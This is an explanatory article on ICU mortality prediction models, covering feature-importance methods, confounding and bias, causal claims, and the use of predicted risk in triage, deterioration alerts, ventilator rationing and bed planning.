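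Most models can't run with inputs missing, so the software fills the gaps with values from other patients. The choice of those patients matters because an age of 75 may raise a patient's risk compared with everyone in the ICU but lower it compared with patients on a geriatric ward. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* compares each patient with a typical one from the same ICU rather than with an empty record, which would describe someone with a blood pressure of zero.

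### One patient, a whole model and a hospital's excess deaths

To rank a model's inputs, analysts usually average each input's absolute SHAP values across all patients. This can make a rare but dangerous condition look unimportant. If a cardiac arrest adds 2 to the log odds of death but only 1% of patients have one, its average absolute value is about 0.04. Age would rank far higher if it moved a typical patient's log odds by 0.3 in either direction.

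Permutation importance also describes the whole model, but it depends on how well the predictions match actual deaths, while SHAP uses only the predictions. An input can have large SHAP values but no permutation importance in new patients if the model has fitted a quirk of its training data. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* (2026) recommends using permutation importance, among other methods, alongside SHAP.

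Neither method measures a hospital's excess deaths. Suppose the average risk of death across all hospitals is 8%. An average group of 1,000 patients would have 80 expected deaths, but one hospital's 1,000 patients are sicker and have 100. SHAP values calculated in percentage points can be added up across patients to divide the 20 additional expected deaths among the model's inputs, and the totals might be 12 for lactate and eight for age.

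If 120 patients then die, the SMR is 1.20. The SHAP values explain only the rise from 80 to 100. The other 20 deaths are in excess of the prediction, and could be due to slow treatment, an illness missing from the model or chance. Poor care might also have contributed to the first rise, if delays in the emergency department allowed patients' lactate to climb before anyone measured it.

### The inputs that recur

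Three studies show what these rankings typically look like. Cheng, Ye and Wei (2026), in *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, predicted deaths among patients with strokes, head injuries and other serious neurological conditions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models for Mortality Prediction in Intensive Care Unit Patients*, studied stroke patients with narrowed or blocked arteries in the brain. *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026) used a small sample of general ICU stays from the US eICU database.

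| Study | Patients or stays | Highest-ranked inputs by SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 6,842, plus 5,236 for external validation | Coma score, ventilation, age, lactate, SOFA score |
| Zhang and colleagues | 5,280 | APACHE III physiology score, suspected infection, age, other illnesses, weight |
| *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline* | 2,353 | Age, lowest oxygen saturation, blood urea nitrogen, lactate, breathing rate |

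Blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, also ranked first in a study of 1,591 ICU patients with lymphoma, reported by HealthDay (2025). Age, blood urea nitrogen, lactate, coma score and ventilation recur in rankings across the field. All of these except lactate are already inputs to APACHE IV, so the rankings mostly confirm what intensive care specialists knew.

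The agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Cheng and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues and the lymphoma study all built their models on MIMIC-IV, a database from a single Boston hospital. If testing or record-keeping at that hospital is unusual, all three rankings could reflect it.

### Why rankings differ

The ranking of features changes with the type of patient. Low urine output ranked first in *Machine Learning Prediction of ICU Mortality and Length of Stay* (2026), a study of patients with an irregular heartbeat. In a sepsis study, *Development of an interpretable machine learning model for predicting in-hospital mortality* (2026), the top feature was lactate dehydrogenase, a marker of tissue damage.

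The ranking of inputs also changes with the type of model, even for the same patients. Ang and colleagues used 36,330 ICU records to predict death within 28 days of leaving the unit. Age, blood urea nitrogen and a stay in the cardiac surgery unit were among the most influential inputs in every type of model they compared. Length of stay ranked first in the random forest but was not among the ten strongest inputs in the logistic regression. The regression was more accurate, with an AUROC of 0.80 against 0.76, so there is no particular reason to trust the random forest's ranking over the regression's.

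Differences between databases can be just as large. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* used the same 16 inputs in several databases. The most important inputs were blood pressure, oxygenation and coma score in the Amsterdam database; type of admission and coma score in the eICU database; and coma score and blood pressure in the Swiss HiRID database. But HiRID did not record the type of admission, so the researchers entered "medical" for every patient. An input that never varies can't help to distinguish patients, so we can't infer anything about Swiss medicine from its absence in the HiRID ranking.

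Feature importance also depends on the time window. In that study, the most recent hours had the most influence on the predictions. One Boston patient's mean blood pressure fell from 75 to 52 in the hours before death, which raised the predicted risk, while the earlier normal readings had little effect. An explanation of the previous day's prediction would probably not have included blood pressure.

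Even refitting one type of model can change how its inputs rank. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) fitted many versions of a model to data from the Framingham heart study. Systolic and diastolic blood pressure were the top two inputs in one version and ranked last in some others. Rankings are not always this unstable. In *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* (2026), the ten leading inputs kept nearly the same order when the researchers changed the training data or left out a whole ICU, with a rank correlation of 0.91, though the training sets overlapped heavily, which makes agreement more likely. A hospital can check its own ranking by refitting the model on resampled patients and seeing which inputs stay near the top.

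### Inputs that share or steal credit

Correlated inputs are a common reason for unstable rankings. Creatinine and blood urea nitrogen, for example, both rise when the kidneys fail. In the extreme case, the two would carry identical information. If together they added 0.8 to a patient's log odds and lactate added 0.5, the result would depend on the method and on how the model happened to use them:

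- If the model uses both equally, SHAP gives each 0.4, so lactate ranks first even though kidney failure matters more to the prediction.
- If the model uses only creatinine, SHAP can give creatinine 0.8 and blood urea nitrogen nothing. The next refit may reverse them.
- If the analyst removes one input and refits the model, the other takes its place and the AUROC stays the same, so each appears worthless when tested alone.

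*Explaining the Unexplained* (2024) describes how splitting credit among correlated inputs can rank an important input below a less important one that isn't closely correlated with any other. *Feature Importance* (2023) covers SHAP and the remove-and-refit method, and questions whether splitting the credit solves the problem. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) argues that nobody can estimate the importance of one input among several that are perfectly correlated.

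Permutation also creates impossible patients when it shuffles one of two related inputs. For example, a patient's diastolic blood pressure may end up higher than their systolic. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) explains that the model then has to extrapolate to cases unlike any in its training data, and the importance partly measures those extrapolations. SHAP can have the same problem when the software fills in missing inputs from other patients.

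Severity scores make the overlap worse. Zhang and colleagues included the APACHE III physiology score alongside age, heart rate and blood urea nitrogen, though they describe the score as built from age and physiological measurements. They acknowledge that this divides importance between the score and its parts. Diagnosis codes can divide it even further. In *xMICD* (2026), each code had its own importance value, so a disease that hospitals record under many codes could look minor until the researchers grouped the codes.

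Testing related inputs together is often more useful than ranking them individually. In Cheng and colleagues' model, the coma score ranked first by SHAP but belonged to the less informative of two groups of inputs. In the external hospitals, a model with only neurological inputs had an AUROC of 0.716, compared with 0.760 for one with only vital signs and laboratory results. Combining the two groups gave 0.792.

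*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) raises a more basic objection to SHAP. It constructs models for which exact Shapley values give credit to inputs that are irrelevant to a prediction and none to inputs that are relevant. These examples prove that SHAP isn't guaranteed to identify the relevant inputs, though they don't show how often mortality models behave this way.

### Asthma and pneumonia

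In the mid-1990s, a US research project compared ways to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. In one dataset, a neural network had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate method, which generated readable rules, produced a rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

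Caruana and colleagues explain that the pattern was real. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was effective enough to bring their risk below average. A hospital that used the prediction to send them home would have taken away the treatment that lowered their risk.

The neural network had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers knew how to correct it for asthma, but they chose logistic regression instead because they couldn't see what else the network had learned. It might, for example, have assigned pregnant women a low risk for the same reason.

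Caruana and colleagues returned to 14,199 of the project's patients, of whom 10.9% had died, and fitted a generalized additive model that also included some pairs of inputs. Its AUROC was 0.858, slightly higher than the 0.846 of a random forest, so the model was readable without losing accuracy. Its curves showed the asthma pattern again, along with a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. They suspect that these patients also got earlier or more intensive care. An analyst can delete such a term from the model or redraw its curve.

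Whether to do so depends on how people will use the model. In a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) called the original pneumonia model correct for insurers but said it needed repair before anyone used it to decide on treatment. Comparing hospitals is closer to the insurer's problem, because expected deaths should reflect typical care. Suppose 6% of pneumonia patients with asthma die at typical hospitals, which send them to intensive care. Another hospital keeps 100 such patients on a general ward, and 12 die. The unedited model gives an SMR of 2.0 for these patients. If an analyst had repaired the model by raising their risk to 12%, the SMR would be 1.0, which would hide the excess deaths.

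In *Risk stratification for in-hospital mortality in sepsis-associated acute kidney injury patients*, a 2026 study of sepsis patients on continuous kidney replacement therapy, higher creatinine lowered the predicted risk of death, even though it is a standard sign of kidney failure. This may be because everyone in the study was already receiving the therapy, so patients with low creatinine had probably started it for another reason, such as severe shock. Low creatinine can also be a sign of frailty, since creatinine comes from muscle. Neither explanation means that raising a patient's creatinine would help.

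### When a test's timing matters more than its result

An input can also predict death because it reflects what staff were thinking. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of 272 laboratory tests, whether a doctor had ordered the test was associated with survival three years later. For 118 of the 174 tests (68%) where they could compare timing with results, the time of day, day of the week and interval since the last test predicted survival better than the result did.

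The timing of a white blood cell count can be a stronger sign of a patient's risk than the result. Among patients with a normal count at 4 a.m., 85.4% survived. At 4 p.m., 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count survived. Agniel and colleagues point out that doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. Survival was also lower when a normal count came within a day of the previous test (78.9%) than when an abnormal count came at least a year after it (over 95%).

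These figures include outpatients, and part of the effect of the hour came from differences between them and inpatients. The gap would probably be smaller within an ICU, where most patients have regular blood tests at all hours. But the frequency of testing can still reflect doctors' concern, because they test sicker patients more often, as *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) notes.

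An input can measure more than its name suggests. In Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia data, most patients had a recorded blood urea nitrogen of zero, which meant that nobody had measured it or that staff assumed it was normal. The model gave these patients a lower risk. The input therefore reflected both kidney function and a doctor's judgment that the patient looked well enough not to need the test.

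### Treatments that mark severity

Treatments, too, rank high mainly because sicker patients receive them. Ventilation and vasopressors were among the leading inputs in Cheng and colleagues' model. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* cites a study of 52,554 ICU patients in which sedatives ranked near the top.

Zhang and colleagues defined the input "suspected infection" by whether staff had given antibiotics and taken samples to look for bacteria, although its name suggests a disease. Of the patients who met this definition, 52% had a recorded death at some point, in hospital or later, compared with 23% of the others. The researchers suggest that the input partly measures how worried the doctors were. Someone who read it as a cause of death might sensibly try to prevent infections, but might also wrongly conclude that antibiotics are dangerous.

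Cheng and colleagues point out that doctors and families may withdraw life support because a patient is deeply unconscious. Some of the link between a low coma score and death may therefore come from those decisions, and the records did not reliably separate deaths that followed withdrawal from other deaths.

### What a hospital can do with the rankings

Feature importance is useful for finding errors in the data. When Caruana and colleagues plotted the risk for each heart rate, the curve had a strange shape, so they looked further. They found that 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero and none had one between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently entered every normal value as zero. A summary figure such as the AUROC would not have revealed this.

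The rankings can also help spot leakage. If brain death or a comfort-care order appears near the top, the model has probably used information from after the prediction time. Less obvious cases need checking too. ICT Health's *Explainable AI improves ICU mortality risk prediction* (2026) describes a model with 98.3% accuracy whose leading inputs were disease groups such as high blood pressure and tumors, not measurements such as lactate or coma score. That may be legitimate, but before trusting the result, a hospital should find out when staff recorded the diagnoses. It should also check the death rate, because if only 5% of patients die, predicting that everyone will survive is 95% accurate.

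Finally, a surprising curve can be worth investigating. In the pneumonia model, predicted risk jumped at about age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might have changed people's insurance or how soon they sought care, and that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently. The second jump might also be an error in the model. A hospital could check the case notes of patients just below and just above 86 to see whether doctors treated them differently.

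Written explanations from a language model need the same checks as any other output. *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* compared 38 of these explanations with the SHAP values for the same predictions, and the average alignment score was only 0.17. A doctor could find an explanation medically convincing even if it had little to do with how the model reached its prediction.

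### What a causal claim needs

To show that something causes deaths, researchers first have to define a change that a hospital could make. For example, they could ask whether giving antibiotics within one hour of arrival instead of three reduces 30-day mortality among patients with suspected sepsis. "Lactate causes deaths" is too vague, because treatments that lower lactate work in different ways and may have different effects.

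Researchers then have to account for confounders, which affect both the treatment and the outcome. Doctors may give antibiotics sooner to patients who look sicker, so early treatment could seem harmful even if it saves lives. As in hospital comparisons, researchers should adjust for how ill patients were on arrival, but not for anything the treatment may have changed, such as lactate six hours later.

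The choice of patients can also mislead. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* (2025) gives the example of comparing two fluids, albumin and the cheaper crystalloids, in patients with a billing code for sepsis. Hospitals are more likely to add the code when they use albumin. Among patients given crystalloids, only the most severe cases get the code, so albumin looks better than it is.

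The same paper warns about immortal time bias, which arises when researchers start counting deaths before patients could have received the treatment. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 die in the first two days. On the third day, doctors give a useless drug to half of the 900 survivors, and 10% of each half later die. The death rate is 10% with the drug (45 of 450) but 26% without it (145 of 550), because everyone who died early counts as untreated. Starting the count on the third day for both groups removes the difference.

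Even a careful analysis can miss a confounder that nobody recorded, such as how frail a patient looked. A randomized trial avoids this problem by using chance to decide who gets the treatment. If delaying antibiotics for some patients would be unethical, a group of hospitals could introduce a faster process one ward at a time, in random order, and compare deaths before and after each ward's change.

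Even a proven cause of death explains a hospital's excess deaths only if its patients are more exposed to that cause than patients elsewhere. If late antibiotics raise the risk of death by two percentage points, and a hospital treats 300 patients late where a typical hospital of its size treats 100, the 200 additional delays account for about four extra deaths. The hospital with 120 deaths and 100 expected would still have 16 unexplained excess deaths.

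## Using predicted mortality to triage patients and allocate beds and staff

Hospitals also use predicted risks to decide which emergency patients to see first, who gets an intensive care bed, and how many beds and staff to plan for. The order in which emergency patients are seen should depend on how much waiting would harm each of them, and the allocation of a bed should depend on how much it would improve a patient's chances, but a predicted risk of death doesn't measure either of these. Errors in individual predictions matter less when planning beds and staff, because only the total has to be right.

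### Risk of death and benefit from treatment

Suppose an ICU has one free bed and two patients who could use it:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death on a ward | 90% | 40% |
| Risk of death in intensive care | 85% | 15% |
| Reduction from intensive care | 5 points | 25 points |

Ranking by risk gives the bed to patient A, while ranking by benefit gives it to patient B. If a hospital faced this choice 100 times, always choosing A would lead to 125 deaths on average (85 in intensive care and 40 on the ward), compared with 105 if it always chose B.

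A standard mortality model gives only one risk, which reflects the care similar patients received in the past, but this calculation needs two. If doctors have sent nearly everyone like patient B to intensive care, the model will put B's risk at about 15%, and B may look well enough for a ward. The same thing happened with the pneumonia patients who had asthma.

Fitting separate models to ICU and ward patients does not solve this. Doctors send sicker patients to the ICU, partly based on signs that aren't in the records, so intensive care could appear harmful even if it saves lives.

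A randomized trial can measure the benefit of ICU admission directly. Guidet and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 24 French hospitals either to promote ICU admission for critically ill patients aged 75 or over, or to continue as usual. The hospitals promoting admission sent 61% of these patients to an ICU, compared with 34% in the other hospitals, but mortality after six months was about the same once the researchers had adjusted for differences between the patients. Admitting many more of these high-risk patients did not save lives on average, though some may still have benefited.

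Where a trial isn't possible, researchers can compare patients who arrived when the ICU was full with similar patients who arrived when it had free beds. The number of free beds affects who gets in but has little to do with how ill the next patient is. This method mainly measures the benefit of intensive care for borderline patients, whom doctors admit only when there is room and for whom triage matters most. It can mislead if the rest of the hospital is also overstretched when the ICU is full.

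### Deciding whom to see first

Most US emergency departments sort patients with the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs life-saving treatment immediately) to 5. To choose between levels 3, 4 and 5, the nurse mainly estimates how many kinds of tests and treatments the patient will need.

Raita and colleagues (2019) compared this scale with several models, using data from 135,470 adult visits to US emergency departments. The models used information available at triage, such as age, vital signs and the reason for the visit, to predict death in hospital or admission to intensive care. The AUROC was 0.74 for the triage scale, 0.84 for a form of logistic regression and 0.86 for a neural network. Most of the improvement therefore came from using more information rather than from using a neural network.

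Models may be most useful for patients in the middle of the triage scale. In a study by Levin and colleagues (2018), nurses put more than 65% of patients at level 3. Their model identified 14,326 of these patients for higher priority, and 6.2% of them went on to have a critical outcome, such as ICU admission, compared with 1.7% of level 3 patients overall. An emergency department could use such a model to prompt staff to reassess these patients. But both studies used past records, so they don't show that using the models would have helped anyone live longer.

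Predicted mortality also differs from urgency. Someone with a severe allergic reaction needs adrenaline within minutes but will very probably survive with it, so a model trained on treated patients may assign them a low risk. A patient with advanced cancer may have a high risk of dying within 30 days but come to no harm from waiting an hour for a prescription. Ideally, a triage model would predict which patients will need urgent treatment and how soon.

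The further ahead a model predicts, the less its predictions reflect how urgently a patient needs care. *Evaluation of the FI-Lab* (2026) describes a frailty index based on 25 common blood tests, which researchers tested on emergency patients in Boston and London. It predicted death within a year better than NEWS2, a British early warning score that gives points for abnormal vital signs. With each increase of one standard deviation in the index, the death rate roughly doubled in Boston and rose by a factor of about 2.5 in London. The index could help doctors decide who needs closer follow-up or a specialist in older people's care, but the result comes too late and is too general for deciding who should see a doctor in the next ten minutes. The same is partly true of the models in Jawad, Shaker and colleagues' *Development and validation of prognostic machine learning models*, which use blood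 tests to predict both short-term and long-term deaths among emergency admissions.

### Predicting death from a photograph

In November 2026, Indra Heckenbach and colleagues published a study in *Nature Communications* that predicted death from photographs of patients' faces, which are available immediately. Staff at Danish emergency departments sometimes photograph patients to avoid mixing them up, and the researchers trained neural networks on these photographs. According to *Face-gazing AI outperforms standard means of predicting mortality* (Pearson, 2026), their scores predicted deaths better than standard measures based on vital signs, blood chemistry or triage level.

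A Chinese commentary by 老孙去也 (2026), *AI开始给人“看相”，还能预卜生死*, describes a study that used 27,660 photographs of patients with a median age of 73 to predict death. The AUROC was 0.80 for death within three days and 0.77 within 30 days. These results are respectable for a single picture, but well below the roughly 0.9 that the best ICU models reach with a day of measurements in a different group of patients.

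The researchers consider the model most useful for finding high-risk patients whom the usual early warning score missed. IT之家's *丹麦最新研究* (2026) reports that the model identified a subgroup of patients rated as low risk whose risk of death was more than 13 times higher. The practical value of this depends on how often low-risk patients die. If one in 1,000 normally dies within three days, a 13-fold risk is 1.3%, so about 987 of every 1,000 flagged patients would survive that period.

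The timing of the photographs is a more serious problem. 老孙去也 points out that, according to the preprint, staff may have taken some of them up to 30 days after admission. A photograph from the fifth day can show effects of illness and treatment that a triage nurse would not see when the patient arrives. To test the model for triage, researchers would need photographs taken on arrival.

They would also need to compare the model with a doctor or nurse who can see the patient. Experienced staff take a patient's appearance into account, which early warning scores leave out. 老孙去也 asks whether doctors would already have recognized the patients whom the model flagged, and researchers can't find that out by comparing the model with a score. In a trial, they could show staff the face score for half of the patients and measure whether it helped staff find more of the people who later deteriorated.

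The model relies on the areas around the eyes, nose and mouth and on skin color, according to IT之家. A hospital with more varied patients than those in Denmark should therefore check the model's calibration for different skin tones before using it. Heckenbach and colleagues also tested the model on Wikipedia photographs of celebrities who had died, but this does not show how well it would work in another emergency department. They propose combining the face score with vital signs, laboratory results and other records, and call for prospective studies.

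### Alerts for patients who get worse on a ward

Patients on general wards can deteriorate between nurses' rounds. Many hospitals have a rapid response team, usually with intensive care training, that staff can call to the bedside. Traditionally, staff call the team when a patient's early warning score, such as NEWS, passes a threshold. Newer systems automatically recalculate each patient's risk from electronic records and alert the team or the ward staff.

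More complex models do not always rank patients better. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) compared how well three proprietary AI scores and three simple ones predicted death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. The AI score eCART had the highest AUROC, 0.895. But the Epic Deterioration Index, an AI score that comes with a widely used American records system, had an AUROC of 0.808, below the 0.829 for NEWS, a simple score. Edelson and Churpek helped to develop eCART, so an independent comparison would be useful.

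The gain from machine learning also depends on which patients a hospital monitors. *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a Danish study of 2,080,765 hospital encounters that compared NEWS with an XGBoost model for predicting death within 24 hours. The table shows how many more deaths the model correctly identified than NEWS did.

| Patients | Additional correct identifications per 10,000 |
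|---|---|
| All | at most 1.9 |
| NEWS of 0 to 4 | 0.9 |
| NEWS of 7 or more | 78.1 |

This is one additional patient for every 128 with a high score, but only one for about every 11,000 with a low score. The result casts some doubt on whether the face model could find many missed patients among those with low scores, although the study of that model covered longer periods and used different information. It also suggests that hospitals could monitor low-risk patients more simply. Leaving blood pressure and temperature out of NEWS reduced identifications by only 0.1 per 10,000 in the low-risk group, while a simplified score reduced them by 60.2 in the high-risk group.

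Hospitals also need evidence that identifying high-risk patients improves their outcomes. In *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020) evaluated an alert system at Kaiser Permanente hospitals in northern California. Nurses at a remote center reviewed the alerts and contacted the hospital's rapid response staff. Because the hospitals adopted the system at different times, the researchers could compare 15,487 stays with an alert to 28,462 in which the same model would have produced one but the hospital was not yet using the system. After adjustment, mortality within 30 days of the alert was 16% lower in relative terms with the system (95% interval 10% to 22%).

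This design used the same model to select both groups, so a change in how staff chose patients could not explain the difference. Its 30-day outcome was also a strength. But the hospitals did not adopt the system in random order, and other improvements made at the same time could account for some of the effect.

### The New Jersey study of automatic alerts

Two reports in the summer of 2026 described lower mortality from AI alerts, but both cover the same study, published in *NEJM AI*, so they count as one piece of evidence. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* describes how alerts in the study, led by Thomas Nahass, went directly to rapid response teams. Europa Press' *Una IA reduce un 18% la mortalidad de los pacientes hospitalizados* (2026) reports an 18% reduction in mortality.

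Nahass and colleagues evaluated the Epic Deterioration Index at 11 hospitals. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, explains that the index uses 31 variables and updates every 15 minutes. When a patient's score rises above 60, the system sends an alert to the rapid response team's mobile phones. The study covered 23,132 high-risk patients and compared results before and after the hospitals introduced the alerts:

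| High-risk patients | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 23.1% | 18.6% |
| Had a rapid response team evaluation | 25.3% | 37.5% |

The 18% is the reduction in the odds of death after risk adjustment, and it applies only to high-risk patients. Without adjustment, the odds fell by about 24%, so differences in the patients appear to explain part of the improvement. For a patient with a 23.1% risk of death, an 18% reduction in the odds would lower the risk to about 19.8%, a relative reduction of 14%. If the alerts caused this reduction, they would still provide a large benefit, with about 33 fewer deaths per 1,000 high-risk patients.

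A comparison of this kind can't easily rule out changes in who counts as high-risk. The index uses nursing assessments and vital signs, and staff trained to watch it may record them more often, which gives each patient more chances to cross 60 briefly. For example, if 231 of 1,000 high-risk patients die before the change, mortality is 23.1%. If the same patients have the same outcomes afterwards, but another 330 less ill patients also cross the threshold and 17 of them die, mortality falls to 18.6% even though no deaths were prevented. Risk adjustment would remove some of this effect, but only as far as it captured how ill the additional patients were.

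The rollout took several years, so other changes, such as better staffing or new treatments, could also have reduced deaths. The study counted only deaths in hospital, so its measured mortality would also fall if the teams' visits led more dying patients to choose hospice care elsewhere.

Even if the program saved lives, the study can't show how much of the benefit came from the model, because the hospitals also trained their staff, changed the records system and sent more teams to the bedside. Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author, said the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm". His view is plausible because the same index ranked patients slightly less accurately than NEWS in the Yale comparison. A hospital might get much of the benefit by connecting a simple score to a well-staffed team.

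The researchers found no significant increase in ICU transfers. Pennic takes this as proof that earlier evaluation prevents unnecessary transfers, but the teams could have prevented some transfers and prompted others.

### Stronger designs and weaker results

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) tested the same index by comparing patients whose scores were just above the alert threshold with those just below it. These patients should be almost equally ill, but only scores above the threshold triggered an alert to nurses and doctors, so differences between the patients are less likely to explain the result. Among 963 patients at one hospital, the alerts reduced escalations in care by 10.4 percentage points (95% interval 0.8 to 20.1).

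The result supports the alerts, but the interval is wide and the effect applies only to patients near the threshold. Death was not the main outcome. "Escalations" included ICU transfers, cardiac arrests and calls to the rapid response team, so fewer calls counted as a success in this study, whereas the New Jersey hospitals introduced their system to produce more of them. A hospital should decide in advance whether it wants its alerts to prevent team calls or to prompt them earlier.

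The trial with the strongest design, Rossetti and colleagues' *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (2024), randomly assigned whole wards to use an alert system called CONCERN or continue with usual care. CONCERN looks for patterns in nurses' records that suggest the nurses are worried. It deliberately uses the kind of information that Agniel and colleagues found in the timing of tests. In about 60,000 hospital stays, the rate of death was 36% lower on wards with the system. Unplanned ICU transfers were 25% higher, possibly because staff moved patients sooner. Such a large reduction in deaths is surprising for a system based on what nurses had already noticed, so it needs confirmation at other hospitals.

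DIHI, Duke University's institute for health innovation, reports that earlier automatic alerts based on NEWS did not reduce ICU transfers or deaths and caused alarm fatigue, in which staff receive so many alerts that they stop responding. Its newer system updates each patient's risk every 20 minutes but waits six hours after an alert before sending another about the same patient.

*Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations*, an overview of earlier reviews, finds mixed evidence on mortality. One meta-analysis found fewer unexpected deaths after hospitals introduced early warning scores, but most of the studies it included were not randomized. The randomized studies did not show a clear reduction in unplanned ICU admissions. Overall, the evidence suggests that alerts can save lives when a team has the time and authority to act on them, but it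 doesn't show that buying a model is enough to reduce mortality.

### SOFA in pandemic rationing plans

When Covid-19 threatened to leave hospitals short of ventilators in 2020, many US states and hospitals adopted plans for deciding who would get one. Most of these plans relied partly on SOFA, the organ-failure score. One influential plan from the University of Pittsburgh converted a patient's SOFA score into one to four points, added points for illnesses likely to shorten the patient's life, and put patients with the lowest totals first.

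Under these plans, patients with a high predicted risk of death would get lower priority for a ventilator during a crisis, whereas an alert system on an ordinary ward would bring them to the team's attention.

Ranking patients by predicted survival works for ventilators if everyone in the queue will die without one, because it is then the same as ranking them by benefit. A patient with a 30% risk of death on a ventilator gains 70 percentage points in chance of survival, while one with an 80% risk gains 20. The method does not work for ICU beds in general, because many patients would survive without one. If patient C has a 5% risk of death on a ward and a 4% risk in intensive care, ranking by survival puts C ahead of patient B, although the bed would reduce B's risk by 25 points and C's by only one.

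SOFA also predicted survival poorly among the patients for whom planners wanted to use it. Raschke and colleagues (2021) calculated the score for 675 patients with Covid-19 pneumonia just before they went on a ventilator. Its AUROC for death was 0.59, compared with 0.66 for age alone. One likely reason is that many of these patients had badly damaged lungs but few other failing organs, so their scores were similar.

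### Black patients' predicted risk

A score that overstates one group's risk of death would lower that group's priority for care. Ashana and colleagues (2021) tested SOFA on 113,158 patients, 24.4% of them Black, at 27 US hospitals. The score overestimated deaths in hospital among Black patients and underestimated them among white patients. In a simulation of rationing, this error kept 9.4% of Black patients, about 2,600 people, out of the highest-priority group.

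Kidney function appears to explain part of the error. SOFA gives one point when creatinine reaches 1.2 milligrams per deciliter and four when it reaches 5, whether the level has been high for years or rose overnight. Chronic kidney disease is more common among Black Americans. For example, two patients might each have five points from their lungs and circulation. If one also has chronic kidney disease and a creatinine of 2.5, that patient's total rises to seven. Under a plan that reserves the top category for scores below six, only the other patient qualifies, even if both are equally likely to survive the infection.

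This problem can exist even when a model has similar AUROCs for each race, as the Philips model does. Planners therefore need to check whether Black and white patients with the same score die at the same rate.

Miller and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern in a separate study of intensive care patients and concluded that plans based on SOFA put Black patients at a disadvantage. Gershengorn and colleagues (2021), however, applied a rationing plan to patients at two Miami hospitals during the pandemic and found no significant association between race or ethnicity and priority. The Miami study was much smaller, and the two studies measured different things. Equal priority scores can still be unfair if they overstate one group's risk, while a difference in scores can be accurate if one group is sicker.

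Researchers have proposed several ways to correct the problem:

- **Leaving out creatinine.** This reduced the racial difference in calibration in Ashana and colleagues' data, but it also discards evidence of new kidney failure, which is a real danger sign.
- **Subtracting a patient's usual creatinine points.** A patient with stable kidney disease would then get no extra points. Hospitals would need earlier blood results, which people with little access to care are less likely to have.
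- **Using a better score.** LAPS2, a score based on laboratory results and vital signs, had an AUROC of 0.76 in the same study, compared with 0.68 for SOFA. It was also better calibrated, but it still overestimated deaths among Black patients.
- **Adjusting for disadvantage.** White and Lo (2021) suggested improving the priority of people from deprived neighborhoods, to offset some of the harm that social inequality had already done to their health.

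The last proposal, an adjustment for deprivation, has a different aim from the others. It can give a bed to someone with a lower chance of survival because planners think that is fair, and testing a model's accuracy can't settle whether they are right. Correcting creatinine, by contrast, makes the prediction more accurate, so people who want to save the most lives should support it as much as those who care mainly about equality.

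Sorting patients into broad categories and holding a lottery within each would also avoid treating small, unreliable differences in scores as important. However, a one-point difference can still put two patients in different categories, so a lottery does not remove the need to correct the score.

### Planning beds and staff

For planning, a hospital can add up individual risks in the same way as it calculates expected deaths, but the risk it needs is usually that of ICU admission. Suppose 400 people come to an emergency department in a day, and a model gives their chances of needing an ICU bed:

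| Patients | Chance of needing an ICU bed | Expected beds |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 3 |
| 80 | 5% | 4 |
| 20 | 20% | 4 |
| **Total: 400** | | **11** |

The total number of beds needed is fairly predictable, even though nobody can say which patients will need them. If the patients' needs are independent, the variance is the sum of p × (1 − p) over all patients, where p is each patient's chance of needing a bed. Here the variance is about 10, so the standard deviation is about 3.2 beds. A hospital with 11 free beds would run short on about 40% of such days, while one with 16 would have enough on about 95% of them.

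Errors in individual predictions matter less for planning beds than for triage, because they can cancel out. If the model is two percentage points too high for 40 of the patients at 5% and two points too low for the other 40, the expected total is still 11, though the same errors could put the wrong patient first in triage. But errors in the same direction add up. A model that overstates every risk by a quarter would predict about 14 beds, so the hospital would staff three it did not need.

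Predicted deaths are a poor substitute for predicted admissions when planning beds. A patient who dies within six hours of reaching the ICU uses far less of the unit's time than one who survives after three weeks on a ventilator. The average number of occupied beds is admissions per day multiplied by the average stay in days, so 11 admissions a day would fill 44 beds if the average stay were four days and 55 if it were five. Summed risks of death are more useful for planning palliative care, although even there some dying patients need much longer support than others.

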